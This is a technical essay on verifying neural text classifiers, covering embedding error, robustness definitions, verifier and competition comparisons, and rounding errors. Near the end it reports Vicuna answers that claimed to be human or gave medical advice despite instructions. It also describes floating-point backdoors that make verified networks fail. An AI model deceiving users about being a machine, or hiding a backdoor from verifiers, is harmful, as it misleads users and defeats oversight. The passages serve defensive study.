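### Errors per verified region

The 0.09% divides the errors among verified regions by the number of all regions, verified or not. A region that never verified makes no promise about any sentence, so including it in the denominator only makes the rate look lower. Dividing by the regions that did verify gives:

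| Robot questions | Verified regions (approx.) | With a known error | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-BERT, ordinary | 87 | 1 | 1.1% |
| Sentence-BERT, robust | 541 | 1 | 0.2% |
| Sentence-BERT, robust and filtered | 744 | 3 | 0.4% |
| GPT 1.3B, robust | 383 | 2 | 0.5% |
| GPT 2.7B, robust | 395 | 1 | 0.3% |

If the true number of regions is 2,890, as the volumes discussed earlier suggest, these shares rise by about another sixth. They are still low, but the highest is over ten times the published maximum. The two ordinary GPT networks had only about a dozen verified regions each, so their zeros are very weak evidence.

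The few affected regions can contain many wrong-class sentences. With robust training on unfiltered boxes, a single region contained 72 wrong-class rewordings. Each negative sentence had at most 16 rewordings, so these came from at least five different negative sentences. Among the sentences that Casadio and colleagues found in the three regions of the filtered version is "You a chump", which comes from "Are you a chump?" and has the same form as a robot question with its first word deleted.

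Some of these errors may come from debatable labels. The negative training sentences include "are robot you you a", which looks like a scrambled version of "Are you a robot?" The list of errors also includes the pair about a computer with feelings, this time as a negative sentence and its rewording, although the original sentence seems to ask whether "you" are human.

If a box contains a wrong-class sentence that the network classifies correctly, the box fails verification and is not counted towards embedding error. Only boxes where the network misclassifies such a sentence are counted, so robust training can increase embedding error by making the network more likely to answer "positive". On robot test sentences with Sentence-BERT, robust training raised the share of positive sentences caught from 91% to 99%, but the share of positive answers that were correct fell from 96% to 85%. With the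 largest GPT embedding, the share of positive answers that were correct fell from 97% to 60%. About half the test sentences are positive, so this network classified roughly two-thirds of the negative sentences as positive.

The filtered boxes show the same effect. Each is built from a subset of the original points, so it can't contain any wrong-class sentence that the larger, unfiltered box excludes. But more of the filtered boxes passed verification, so the number of verified boxes containing wrong-class sentences rose from one to three.

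### Sentences the measure misses

Embedding error depends on which wrong-class sentences are tested. Testing more of them can raise the error but never lower it, so any finite sample gives only a lower bound. The zeros for medical queries come from 12,709 rewordings of about 1,050 negative sentences, taken from randomly chosen parts of Reddit. Most of these probably have little to do with health. A harder test would use sentences that sound like medical queries but aren't, such as a question about a sick character in a television series.

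Even if a test finds no failures, sentences like the ones tested could still fail at a low rate. When none of $n$ independent cases fails, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true failure rate is about $3/n$. Rewordings of one sentence are far from independent, so it is safer to count only the original sentences in $n$, which gives a limit of about 0.3%.

The test also leaves out faulty rewordings of positive sentences. Casadio and colleagues present embedding error as a check on both assumptions, but $V$ contains only rewordings of negative sentences. "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" came from a positive sentence, so the test would count it as a positive rewording correctly inside its region. It is certain to be inside if it was used to build the box.

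According to the annotators, about 20% of Vicuna's robot rephrasings had the wrong label, and the average robot box used about four rephrasings. If the faulty ones all came from the same few original sentences, about a fifth of the boxes would contain one. If they were spread at random, about 60% would. These rough estimates rest on only 50 rephrasings, and they describe the boxes before filtering and verification, which would both remove some of the faulty cases. But the rate would have to fall by a factor of hundreds to reach 0.09%.

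The generalisability column, which gives the share of positive rewordings inside verified regions, has a related flaw. Casadio and colleagues almost certainly tested the regions on the same rewordings they used to build them. For robot questions, the column's denominator of 44,013 is exactly the sum of the 14,450 typos, 17,340 word-level edits and 12,223 Vicuna rephrasings generated for the boxes, and the medical total matches in the same way. A fresh set would also have five typos and six word-level edits per sentence, but the number of Vicuna rephrasings per sentence varied, so a fresh set would be very unlikely to give the same total on both datasets.

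A box always contains the points that define it, so the share of rewordings inside verified boxes has to be close to the share of boxes verified. For the medical boxes, filtering removed 3.8% of the rewordings and Marabou verified 73.47% of the filtered boxes, so about 70.7% of all the rewordings should be inside verified boxes. The reported figure is 70.6%. Casadio and colleagues were surprised that filtering raised generalisability while shrinking the boxes, and suggested that the boxes had become more precise. A simpler explanation is that Marabou verified more boxes after filtering. These figures give no evidence about new sentences, because the rewordings they count are the ones used to define the boxes.

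### The case against distance

Better rewordings and stricter filters would not answer a more basic objection. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021) argue in *The King is Naked* that natural language processing took its notion of robustness from work on images, where it made more sense. For models that read words, they distinguish robustness at every vector in a ball from robustness at only those vectors in the ball that correspond to words. The first implies the second, but not the reverse, because the ball also contains vectors that correspond to no word.

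They also object that both versions cover too little of language. A model that is robust around "the movie was good" should also handle "the film was nice", but the guarantee does not extend to "an enjoyable thriller", because swapping words one for one or deleting them will not turn the first sentence into that phrase.

A verified region in embedding space can contain words that should change the network's answer. Embeddings often place words such as "good" and "bad" close together because they appear in similar contexts. A sentiment classifier that gives the same answer throughout a region containing both is robust because it ignores the difference it is supposed to detect.

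As an alternative, La Malfa and Kwiatkowska define robustness to a linguistic rule. A rule $R$ turns a sentence $s$ into a set of new sentences $S'$ that show some phenomenon, such as negation or sarcasm. An ideal judge, which they call an oracle, knows the right answer for each new sentence and rejects any that don't suit the task, such as a recipe among film reviews. If $p$ is the model's usual performance and $p'$ its performance on the new sentences, the model is robust to the rule when

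$$\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim S'}[p'] \ge p - \tau$$

for some small tolerance $\tau$. The answer no longer has to stay the same. If the rule turns "the movie was good" into "the movie was not good", a robust model has to change its answer.

The experiments used sentence templates with known labels to test small sentiment classifiers with about 40,000 parameters. The classifiers got about 90% of ordinary test sentences right. On negated sentences, the four architectures averaged between 40% and 48%, which is no better than guessing. BERT, a much larger model trained on a great deal of text, reached 79% on negation, 70% on sentences with mixed sentiment and 85% on sarcasm.

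Networks trained with interval bounds were generally no better than ordinary ones on these phenomena. On negation, interval training raised the accuracy of convolutional networks from 38% to 50% or 47%, depending on $\epsilon$, but this is no better than chance. On mixed sentiment, it lowered the accuracy of fully connected networks from 47% to below 30%.

This experiment is weaker than the argument it supports. The training regions had $\epsilon$ of 0.001 or 0.01 in an embedding space about 3.17 across, so they probably contained few words besides the original. Training on regions large enough to be useful might have had a different effect. Robustness training was also not designed to teach a network about negation, so its failure to do so is unsurprising.

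The alternative has drawbacks too. In practice the oracle is a person or a template written by a person, and the result is an average measured over a finite set of sentences, so it guarantees nothing about sentences outside that set. The average can also hide a few sentences on which the model always fails, and an attacker needs only one. A proof over every listed combination of substitutes, like those of Jia and colleagues, gives a stronger guarantee about a narrower range of sentences.

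Semantic boxes address some of the criticism because they include paraphrases as well as word swaps, so they could cover "an enjoyable thriller" if someone generated it. But they still require the same answer for every vector in the box, which assumes that nothing inside should get a different answer. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska's objection to that assumption still holds, and the faulty Vicuna rephrasings support it.

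### The same gap in images

A region of images can also contain inputs that deserve another label. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019), researchers altered 100 handwritten digits from MNIST, limiting the size of each change. They tried to make people see a different digit without changing the network's answer. On the images where people did see a different digit, a network trained to resist small changes matched the human label 38% of the time, compared with 54% for an ordinary network.

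*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) reports a similar experiment, in which an image editor enforced the limit and 40 people labeled the results. Networks that were more robust in the usual sense tended to agree with people less often. If a region crosses a real boundary between classes, a network that is robust over the whole region must be wrong on one side of that boundary.

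People have to supply the labels in this kind of study. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) found that an earlier algorithm for generating such images did not label them correctly, and used human labels instead. It also found that a network can become fairly robust to both kinds of altered image if it is trained on both at the same time rather than one after the other.

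Any vector in a region of image inputs can be displayed as an image, so a person can look at the corners of a proposed region and reject it if a 3 has become an 8. This check doesn't work for text, because a person can't read a corner of a 30-dimensional box of sentence embeddings as a sentence.

### Controllers with physical inputs

The gap between a network's input vectors and their meaning is easiest to close when the inputs are physical quantities. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024) present a language in *Vehicle* for writing specifications in ordinary units and translating them into the units the network uses. They call the lack of a practical way to connect a proof about a network's vectors with a proof about the system around it the "embedding gap".

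Their example is a car on a straight road 6 units wide, with a crosswind and a slightly inaccurate position sensor. The wind changes by at most 1 per time step, and the sensor is off by at most 0.25. A small network receives the current reading $r$ and the previous reading $r'$, both measured from the centre of the road, and returns a change in sideways velocity $v$. The car stays on the road if

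$$|v + 2r - r'| < 1.25 \quad \text{whenever } |r| \le 3.25 \text{ and } |r'| \le 3.25$$

The limit of 3.25 is half the width of the road plus the largest sensor error. An engineer who knows nothing about neural networks can judge whether this condition makes sense.

The network, however, takes inputs between 0 and 1. The system converts each reading with $x = (r + 4)/8$, so the range from −3.25 to 3.25 becomes 0.09375 to 0.90625. Substituting $r = 8x_1 - 4$ and $r' = 8x_2 - 4$ turns the condition into

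$$2.75 < v + 16x_1 - 8x_2 < 5.25$$

The verifier has to prove this condition, whose numbers no longer mean anything to an engineer. Someone converting by hand could easily use the wrong range or swap the two inputs, and the verifier would then prove the wrong property without reporting an error. Vehicle does the conversion automatically. It sends Marabou one query for each way of violating the condition, and converts any counterexample back into sensor readings.

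The full argument has three steps. Daggitt and colleagues use Agda, a program for writing and checking proofs, to show that any controller satisfying the first condition keeps the car on the road. They use Vehicle to show that the second condition implies the first, and Marabou to prove the second condition for the actual network. Vehicle also produces a loss function from the same specification, so that the network is trained toward the same property that is verified.

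The specification could still be wrong. The wind could change faster than the model assumes, and the proof assumes exact arithmetic, while real networks round their numbers. The Agda proof also depends on Vehicle correctly reporting that the network passed. But these assumptions are stated in terms that people can check against the road and the sensor.

This works because the conversion is a known formula with an inverse. Every vector in the region corresponds to exactly one pair of readings, and the right behaviour for each pair follows from the physics. A sentence embedding has no such inverse, and no comparable theory determines the right behaviour for each sentence. Daggitt and colleagues say that their method does not easily apply to language or vision, which lack clear criteria for correctness. For the chatbot, the counterpart of the condition on $r$ and $r'$ would be a formula true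 of exactly the sentences that ask whether the chatbot is a machine, and such a formula would leave little need for a trained classifier.

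## Why verification rates from different studies are hard to compare

Two engineers who verify controllers for the same car can check that they proved the same thing, because the condition is in ordinary units. The percentage of text regions verified has no such fixed meaning. It depends on at least six things:

$$\text{rate} = R(N, E, \{S_i\}, P, V, T)$$

A verification rate depends on the network, the embedding, the regions, the property, the verifier and the time limit. Two studies usually differ in several of these at once, so a difference in their rates can't be attributed to any one of them.

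### One network and four verifiers

Casadio and colleagues ran four verifiers on the medical classifier that they had trained on Polyjuice boxes:

| Verifier | Regions | Verified |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | rotated boxes | 88.41% |
| Marabou | rotated boxes | 82.24% |
| ERAN | rotated boxes | 57.36% |
| CORA | zonotopes | 55.73% |
| CORA | rotated boxes | 29.10% |

The box results all come from the same network and the same boxes, but if four teams had published them separately, a reader could easily conclude that the first team had trained a far more robust network than the last. A sound verifier's rate is a lower bound on the share of regions where the network is robust, so the true share is at least 88%. ERAN's rate is therefore at least 31 percentage points below the true share, and CORA's is at least 59 points below.

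Marabou and α,β-CROWN are both complete, but their verification rates differ by 6 percentage points, or about 61 of the 989 boxes. Even a complete tool can run out of time, which presumably happened to Marabou on boxes that the faster α,β-CROWN could finish. The published comparison lists neither time limits nor hardware, so we can't tell how much of the gap a longer run would close. It also doesn't show whether α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in the remaining 12% of boxes or timed out on them.

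Elsewhere in the same paper, Casadio and colleagues write that Marabou achieves higher verifiability than α,β-CROWN, and they credit the precision of the Reluplex algorithm. However, their table shows higher verifiability for α,β-CROWN. Precision is also unlikely to explain a gap between these tools, because both are complete and therefore exact when they finish.

The two CORA results are for different regions. The zonotopes fit the rewordings more tightly, which makes the property easier to verify, so the rise from 29% to 56% combines this effect with any benefit to CORA's calculations. Casadio and colleagues warn against comparing the shapes directly because Marabou and α,β-CROWN don't accept zonotopes, though they could have got around this by placing a linear layer in front of the network. They also conclude from the table that rotating the boxes is effective, but the table has no results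 for unrotated boxes to compare with.

No conversion factor can correct for the choice of verifier. On the ordinary medical network, Marabou verified 1.2 times as many Polyjuice boxes as ERAN but 7.6 times as many cubes. On the robot network trained with word-level augmentation, it verified 47 times as many word-level boxes (11.30% against 0.24%). Changing the verifier can also reverse a ranking. On Polyjuice boxes, the network trained on cubes had a higher verification rate than the one trained on Polyjuice boxes under ERAN, but a lower rate under Marabou.

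### The same epsilon in different embeddings

Pixel values have a fixed range, so a change of 2/255 is the same change in brightness in every study of ordinary photographs, but embeddings have no natural unit. If someone multiplies every sentence vector by 10 and divides the classifier's first-layer weights by 10, the system still gives the same answer to every sentence, but a cube with $\epsilon = 0.05$ now covers only what a cube with $\epsilon = 0.005$ covered before. For the ordinary medical network, this would raise ERAN's rate at $\epsilon = 0.05$ from 5% to 98%.

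Verification rates at the same $\epsilon$ are also hard to compare across different numbers of dimensions, because the corners of an epsilon-cube in $m$ dimensions are $\epsilon\sqrt{m}$ from its centre. For $\epsilon = 0.05$, this distance is 0.27 in 30 dimensions and 0.98 in the 384 dimensions that Sentence-BERT produces. Many sentence embeddings have length 1, and two such vectors 0.98 apart have a cosine similarity of 0.52. This is below the 0.6 threshold that Casadio and colleagues use to discard rewordings as too different.

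Boxes built from rewordings avoid the problem of scale because they grow and shrink with the embedding, but their volumes still depend on the embedding's scale. Casadio and colleagues report that boxes from the GPT-based embeddings were 52 to 55 orders of magnitude larger in volume than those from Sentence-BERT, and connect this with the GPT-based boxes' lower verification rates. In 30 dimensions, that corresponds to sides about 55 to 70 times as long. Some of the difference may only reflect the embeddings' units, which do not affect whether a network is robust.

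Earlier studies often omit information needed to interpret $\epsilon$. Casadio and colleagues tabulate 16 of these studies and list the word embedding as "not specified" for seven, including three of the four that use epsilon-balls. Some of the models in those seven studies probably learn their own word vectors during training, in which case the scale of the vectors could change from one training run to the next.

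Some studies report a radius instead of a percentage. Brau and colleagues note that different communities use "robustness", "certification" and "verification" inconsistently. In their usage, verification checks a given region, while certification returns a radius within which the answer is stable. The percentage of regions verified and the average radius can rank networks differently. Suppose network A has exact robust radii of 0.01, 0.01, 0.10 and 0.10 around four sentences, and network B has a radius of 0.04 around each of the same sentences. Network A has the larger average radius, 0.055 against 0.04, but at a radius of 0.03 it is robust on only two of the sentences, while network B is robust on all four.

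| Measure | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Verified at $\epsilon = 0.03$ | 50% | 100% |
| Verified at $\epsilon = 0.05$ | 50% | 0% |
| Average radius | 0.055 | 0.04 |

A study that uses $\epsilon = 0.03$ would recommend B, and a study that uses $\epsilon = 0.05$ or the average radius would recommend A. Both would be correct about what they measured. Plotting the rate against $\epsilon$ for both A and B would show how the comparison changes with $\epsilon$.

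Counting changed words gives a more meaningful unit, but it has the same problem. Three changes are nearly a third of a ten-word headline but about 1% of a 250-word review. Studies also use different lists of allowed substitutes. For continuous changes to word vectors, Liu and colleagues define a property that lets each word in a chosen set move by up to $\epsilon$, so the size of the region depends on both $\epsilon$ and the number of words in the set.

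### Different definitions of robustness

Even with the same regions, two studies may be proving different properties. Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, compared four definitions. Each applies to every point $x$ within $\epsilon$ of an input $\hat{x}$ with labelled class $y$:

- Classification robustness: $N(x)$ gives class $y$.
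- Strong classification robustness: the probability $N(x)_y$ is greater than some threshold $\eta$, such as 0.52.
- Standard robustness: $\|N(x) - N(\hat{x})\| \le \delta$, so the scores can change only by a limited amount.
- Lipschitz robustness: $\|N(x) - N(\hat{x})\| \le L\,\|x - \hat{x}\|$, so the change in the scores must be small in proportion to the change in the input.

Lipschitz robustness implies standard robustness with $\delta = L\epsilon$, because $x$ is never more than $\epsilon$ away from $\hat{x}$. Strong classification robustness implies ordinary classification robustness if $\eta$ is at least 0.5, since no other class can then have a higher probability. With a lower threshold, the implication can fail. If $\eta = 0.4$ and three classes have probabilities of 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05, the first class passes the threshold but the second has a higher probability.

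Classification robustness, which requires the predicted class to stay the same, and standard robustness, which limits the change in the scores to $\delta$, don't imply each other. Suppose a network gives an image a 51% probability of being a 7, and the next most likely digit is a 9. If a small change to the image raises that probability to 91%, classification robustness holds because the class is the same, but standard robustness fails for any reasonable $\delta$. If the probability instead drops to 49% and 9 becomes the most likely digit, classification robustness fails, but standard robustness can still hold.

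In the 2021 study, Casadio and colleagues measured how much this matters in practice. They trained four small networks on pictures of clothing, one in the ordinary way and three with a penalty for violating one of the definitions. Marabou then checked each network on cubes with $\epsilon = 0.1$ around 200 test images:

| Property verified | Ordinary training | Trained for strong classification | Trained for standard | Trained for Lipschitz |
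|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 1.5% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 34.0% |
| Standard, $\delta = 10$ | 0.5% | 1.0% | 65.8% | 100.0% |
| Lipschitz, $L = 10$ | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The last network's rate is 34%, 100% or 0%, depending on the definition of robustness. The two networks in the middle columns have the same rate for classification robustness, but for standard robustness one network's rate is 66 times the other's.

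The thresholds account for part of this. With $L = 10$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the Lipschitz property lets the scores move by at most 1, whereas standard robustness with $\delta = 10$ lets them move by 10. A network whose scores move by 5 therefore fails the Lipschitz test but passes the standard one. A limit of 10 also lets the class change if the margin is below 20, because one score can fall by 10 while another rises by 10. A reported rate of "standard robustness" therefore means little without $\delta$ and the range of the scores. The zeros in the last row may partly reflect the solver's limits, since Casadio and colleagues conclude that Lipschitz robustness is not yet feasible for solvers such as Marabou.

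No whole number of images out of 200 gives 65.8%, but 131 out of 199 does, so the count may be missing one image.

Casadio and colleagues advise against both classification definitions where possible, partly because a region may cross a real boundary between classes, where the answer should change. This is a good reason to choose the regions carefully. But a filter for questions like "Are you a robot?" has to decide whether to disclose, so the failure that matters is a change of class, which a limit on the scores doesn't rule out.

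A property's name may not match what the verifier checked. For example, *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) defines Lipschitz robustness but verifies a weaker property that is effectively equivalent to standard robustness. Any counterexample to the weaker property also violates Lipschitz robustness, but a proof of the weaker property does not establish Lipschitz robustness.

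Claims about global robustness need another definition. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) explains that a network that uses more than one class can almost never have classification robustness around every input, because inputs just either side of a class boundary get different classes. Lipschitz robustness can hold globally, since its global version is Lipschitz continuity. A percentage from a study of global robustness is therefore unlikely to be comparable with one from a study of local classification robustness.

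### What counts as a success

Two studies can agree on everything so far and still divide by different totals. Suppose they test networks P and Q on the same 100 sentences, with these results:

| Result | Network P | Network Q |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassified | 2 | 20 |
| Classified correctly and proved robust | 70 | 64 |
| Classified correctly, counterexample found | 20 | 14 |
| Classified correctly, undecided | 8 | 2 |

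The first study divides by all 100 sentences, which gives certified accuracies of 70% for P and 64% for Q. The second verifies only the sentences that each network classifies correctly, and reports 70 out of 98 for P, or 71%, and 64 out of 80 for Q, or 80%. The ranking reverses on the same data because the second study excludes the 20 sentences that Q misclassified, but only 2 for P.

Studies that compare each point with the network's own answer, such as Liu and colleagues', also count an error as a success if the network makes it throughout the region. If this were true of 15 of Q's 20 errors and both of P's, the rates would be 79% for Q and 72% for P. The choice between labels and the network's own answers matters most for small regions. As a region shrinks to a point, the rate based on labels approaches the network's accuracy, while the rate based on its own answers approaches 100%.

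Studies must also choose how to count undecided cases. Verifiability counts them as failures, so a rate can rise simply because the verifier ran for longer or on a faster machine. Leaving them out of the total can give a weak verifier a high rate if it settles only the easy cases. It is better to report proofs and counterexamples separately, since together they limit the true rate from below and above. For example, SuperSimple's results on safeNLP place the true rate between 15% and 39%.

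Some robustness percentages come from attacks or random sampling rather than a verifier. In the 2021 study, Casadio and colleagues distinguish three measures: the share of regions a verifier proves, the share where an attack finds no violation, and the share of random points that satisfy the property. Random points satisfied standard robustness 100% of the time and strong classification robustness more than 98% of the time, figures they call deceptively high. They call the measure based on random points "constraint accuracy", but in an earlier system called DL2, that term means the measure based on attacks.

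Randomised smoothing results also depend on a confidence level. Suppose a model classifies 890 of 1,000 copies of a 20-word sentence as positive, with only two words visible in each copy. The method certifies the classification against changes to four words at 95% confidence, but only three at 99.9%. Published studies use both levels, so a study using 95% can report larger radii for the same model. Results at either level should be listed separately from deterministic proofs.

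### What the annual competition holds fixed

The verification competition removes many of these differences. Ladner and colleagues explain that every tool receives the same network and query files, with the same time limit for each problem. The organisers run the tools on rented machines of equal cost. Teams choose from three types of machine, two with a graphics processor and one with 64 virtual processors but no graphics processor.

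The time limits in one problem set should add up to no more than six hours, although two sets in the 2026 main track exceeded this. The 1,080 safeNLP problems, at 20 seconds each, use exactly six hours. With fewer problems, each could have had a longer limit, so whether a problem is solved within the time limit depends partly on how many problems are in the set.

Participants set their tools' parameters, propose many of the problem sets and vote on which sets belong in the main track. This helps keep the problems relevant to the people who build verifiers but makes the percentages hard to interpret outside the competition. For example, a low rate on the vision transformers partly reflects the α,β-CROWN team's decision to leave out easy cases.

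The scoring also gives a "holds" answer the same 10 points whether it is based on a proof or on weaker evidence, unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. SobolBox, for example, samples the network, searches for extreme outputs, and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound. NNV and its successor n2v include methods with only probabilistic guarantees.

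For each problem set, the organisers divide a tool's points by the highest number that any tool achieved:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{points of this tool}}{\text{points of the best tool}}$$

The final score is the sum of a tool's benchmark scores, which depend on how the other entrants did. On the vision transformer benchmark, α,β-CROWN's 123 reported proofs earned 61.5 points because ACT reported 200. Without ACT, they would have earned 100, provided no other tool had beaten 123.

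Every problem set has equal weight, whatever its size. If the best tool solves everything, one problem in the smallest main-track set, which has 12, counts as much as 90 safeNLP problems. A single incorrect result in the 12-problem set loses 150 points, more than the 120 available for solving the whole set.

Scores from different years are not comparable either. The main track had 16 problem sets in 2025 and 24 in 2026, which raised the maximum score from 1,600 to 2,400. PyRAT also moved from a CPU-only machine to one with a graphics processor. Even within a year, the ranking can depend on the scoring rule. Kaulen and colleagues report that NNV and nnenum would have swapped fifth and sixth place in 2025 under an alternative scoring scheme.

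### Results on the text problems

All thirteen tools entered safeNLP in 2026. The results of the two highest-placed tools and SuperSimple show how different a score and a verification rate can be:

| Tool | Proved | Counterexamples | Undecided | Verification rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 418 | 662 | 0 | 39% | 100 |
| Vibecheck | 418 | 662 | 0 | 39% | 100 |
| SuperSimple | 161 | 662 | 257 | 15% | 76 |

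Under the rule above, SuperSimple gets 76 points out of 100 although it proved only 39% of the properties that hold. Finding a counterexample earns as many points as a proof, and most of these problems have a counterexample, so the score is not a verification rate.

The 39% for the two leading tools describes the classifiers and boxes in the set. It doesn't show whether another embedding or training method would do better, because the competition ranks tools on fixed networks. The figure also combines robot and medical problems, which had very different rates in the experiments by Casadio and colleagues. Since two tools have now solved every problem, safeNLP can no longer distinguish between the best verifiers.

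Some criticism of how the field evaluates verifiers comes from inside the competition. Konstantin Kaulen, one of its organisers, entered SuperSimple partly because complete verification needs more and more computation and leading tools are hard to configure. A simple tool on modest hardware gives a better idea of what a non-expert could achieve and reveals which problem sets have become too easy to measure progress. A company that wants to check its own chatbot may not be able to match the rate of a winning tool whose developers chose the settings.

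Using fixed networks also hides variation caused by the random seed used in training. The title of *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustance Across Model Seeds* indicates that networks differing only in this seed can differ greatly in certified robustness. A comparison of training methods based on one network each may therefore mostly reflect chance.

### A common format for queries

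Sharing the exact queries would remove much of the uncertainty about regions and properties. VNN-LIB 2.0, Roy and colleagues' query language, makes this easier than the loosely specified version 1.0 did because it has strict types and parsers for C++, Python, Julia and OCaml. In 2026 every main-track problem set included a 2.0 version, though tools fell back on version 1.0 for unsupported features. The organisers plan to use only version 2.0 next year.

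Version 2.0 can also express more properties. The team that created one set of aircraft-taxiing problems needed a condition linking the network's outputs to its inputs. The older format could not express this, so they added connections that copied the inputs to the output layer, and the network in the file differed slightly from the original. Version 2.0 allows several networks, or several uses of one network, in a single query. This makes it possible to compare the outputs for two inputs that both vary, which global definitions of robustness require.

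The query file for a safeNLP problem doesn't need to contain the original sentence, its rewordings or the embedding that produced the file's numbers. Without these, someone could rerun the proof from the file and the network, but couldn't check whether a new sentence falls inside the verified box.

### What a study needs to report

Casadio and colleagues ask for studies of text verification to state whether their regions are geometric or semantic and which kinds of rewording they used. They also ask for the regions' volume, generalisability and embedding error. These would help a reader judge what the regions contain, but two studies could report all of them and still have incomparable rates. A comparable study also needs to provide:

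- the trained network and the embedding, including any rotation, scaling or reduction in dimensions;
- the regions as query files, with the sentences and rewordings used to build them;
- the definition of robustness, including its thresholds and whether it uses the labelled class or the network's own answer;
- the numbers of inputs misclassified, proved, refuted and undecided, for each class and with training and test sentences kept apart;
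- the verifier's version and settings, the hardware and the time limit, or the confidence level and number of samples for a probabilistic method;
- the results for several values of $\epsilon$, if the regions are cubes or balls, and for several training seeds, if the study compares training methods.

The files matter most because they let other people repeat the measurement with a different verifier or property, or calculate the rate from a different total. The aircraft networks and properties from the 2017 Reluplex experiments remained available, so the 2026 competition could show that newer tools solve the cases on which Reluplex timed out. From the 2017 percentages alone, nobody could tell whether the networks or the verifier caused those timeouts.

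## What the proof guarantees in a running system

Suppose an operator places one of these classifiers in front of a chatbot, and a user types "Are you a robot?" Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The embedding network turns the tokens into 384 numbers, and a fixed rotation and reduction bring these down to 30. If the classifier labels those 30 numbers positive, the system tells the user that it is a machine.

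The proof covers only the classifier, and earlier steps determine which 30 numbers the classifier receives. The embedding of "Thanks, that helps. By the way, are you a robot?" describes the whole message, so it may fall well outside the box around the question alone. "What about you?" only makes sense after the previous message, which the embedding may not include. If the operator switches to a newer embedding network, every vector changes, so the old boxes and proofs no longer apply.

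The last step is safe if the system sends a fixed reply, but it may not be if the system instructs a language model how to respond. Casadio and colleagues told Vicuna to answer any medical question with one set sentence declining to give advice. Some answers contained the sentence and then gave explicit medical advice. With a similar instruction for questions about whether the system was a robot, at least five answers said it was human. Vicuna dates from 2023, and newer models follow instructions much better, but there is still no proof that a model will follow an instruction.

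### Rounding errors

The proof doesn't fully cover even the classifier's step, because most verifiers prove statements about a network that computes with exact real numbers, while computers round. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, evaluating $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ from left to right gives 0, while the 64-bit format gives the correct answer of 1. The result can also depend on the order of operations, since $2^{24} - 2^{24} + 1$ gives 1 in both formats.

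These errors are usually harmless. The two-input network used earlier to illustrate verifiers has a margin of at least 0.2 everywhere in its square, and 32-bit rounding would change that by less than a millionth. But suppose the program adds 100 million to the margin and later subtracts it, which changes nothing in exact arithmetic. In the 32-bit format, neighbouring numbers near 100 million are 8 apart, so a margin of 0.2 comes out as 0.

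*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tested both situations on three image classifiers. The certifier, which has a machine-checked correctness proof, certifies an input at radius $\epsilon$ if the margin at that input exceeds $L\epsilon$, where $L$ limits how fast the margin can change. On the original networks, Murray found false certificates only at radii of about two millionths or less, and a search at the standard radii found none.

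Murray then manipulated the networks so that large constants entered the calculation and cancelled out. The digit classifier's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images. The search found that 24 of those certificates were false. On CIFAR-10 it found 370 false certificates, or 7.9% of the total. The search can miss failures, so the true numbers may be higher.

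*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) had already found false results from two verifiers. Szász and colleagues went further and hid backdoors in a digit classifier. These backdoors respond to the computer running the classifier instead of the image. A few added neurons give different outputs depending on the precision or the order of additions, and these outputs can switch the network to wrong answers. One version classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit. Another, on a graphics processor, classified 98.11% correctly when it processed images in batches of ten and 0.11% when it processed them one at a time.

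Szász and colleagues ran eight verifiers in ten configurations on 100 test images. Every configuration certified at least one image on a network with a precision backdoor. Every configuration also certified at least one image on a network with the hardest order-based backdoor, although that backdoor never activated in the eight environments they tried.

All of the large failures required someone to tamper with the network, so an operator who trains a small classifier in-house faces much less risk than one who downloads a network from an unknown source.

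### Proofs that allow for rounding

Murray's remedy is to demand a larger margin:

$$M_c(x) > L\epsilon + D$$

Here $D$ is a proven limit on how much rounding can reduce the margin, both at $x$ and anywhere else in the ball. The new check rejected every certificate that Murray's counterexamples had disproved, and it certified nothing on the manipulated networks at the standard radii. On the original digit classifier, the share of test images certified fell only from 95.74% to 95.50%. On CIFAR-10 it fell from 46.12% to 18.90%, though measuring the actual rounding errors in a 64-bit run raised it to 32.95%. The text classifiers in safeNLP have about a fiftieth as many parameters as the smallest of Murray's networks, so the check would probably reduce their certified share only slightly.

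Few other tools account for rounding. Murray lists α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT, CORA and NNV among those that assume exact arithmetic. ERAN does account for rounding, but its 32-bit mode certified almost nothing on four of the five networks in Murray's comparison.

Another approach is to verify the program code itself, including every rounding step. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested eight general program verifiers on 912 problems, and none correctly proved more than 76. One, PeSCo, incorrectly reported up to 27 properties as true.

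An operator can also make the arithmetic predictable. Szász and colleagues note that interval bounds are sound for the deployed network if they follow its exact precision, rounding and order of operations. *TAO* (2025) reports that removing the variation from deployed systems substantially reduces performance and takes substantial engineering work. Those drawbacks matter for a large language model, but a classifier with 4,000 parameters can run its operations in a fixed order on an ordinary processor with no noticeable delay.

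### Counterexamples close to the boundary

Rounding also makes it harder to judge a proposed counterexample. Earlier editions of the annual verification competition accepted violations within a fixed tolerance, even if the input was slightly outside the region. Ladner and colleagues explain that the tolerance changes the problem, because a property can hold on the original region and fail on the enlarged one. One tool could then prove the property while another returned an accepted counterexample.

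For example, the linear classifier from the first section has margin $x_1 + x_2 - 0.5$. On the square with $\epsilon = 0.24999$ around $(0.6, 0.4)$, the smallest margin is 0.00002, at the lower-left corner. The classifier is robust on this square, but decreasing both coordinates by just 0.00001 from that corner produces a tie, which the query counts as a violation.

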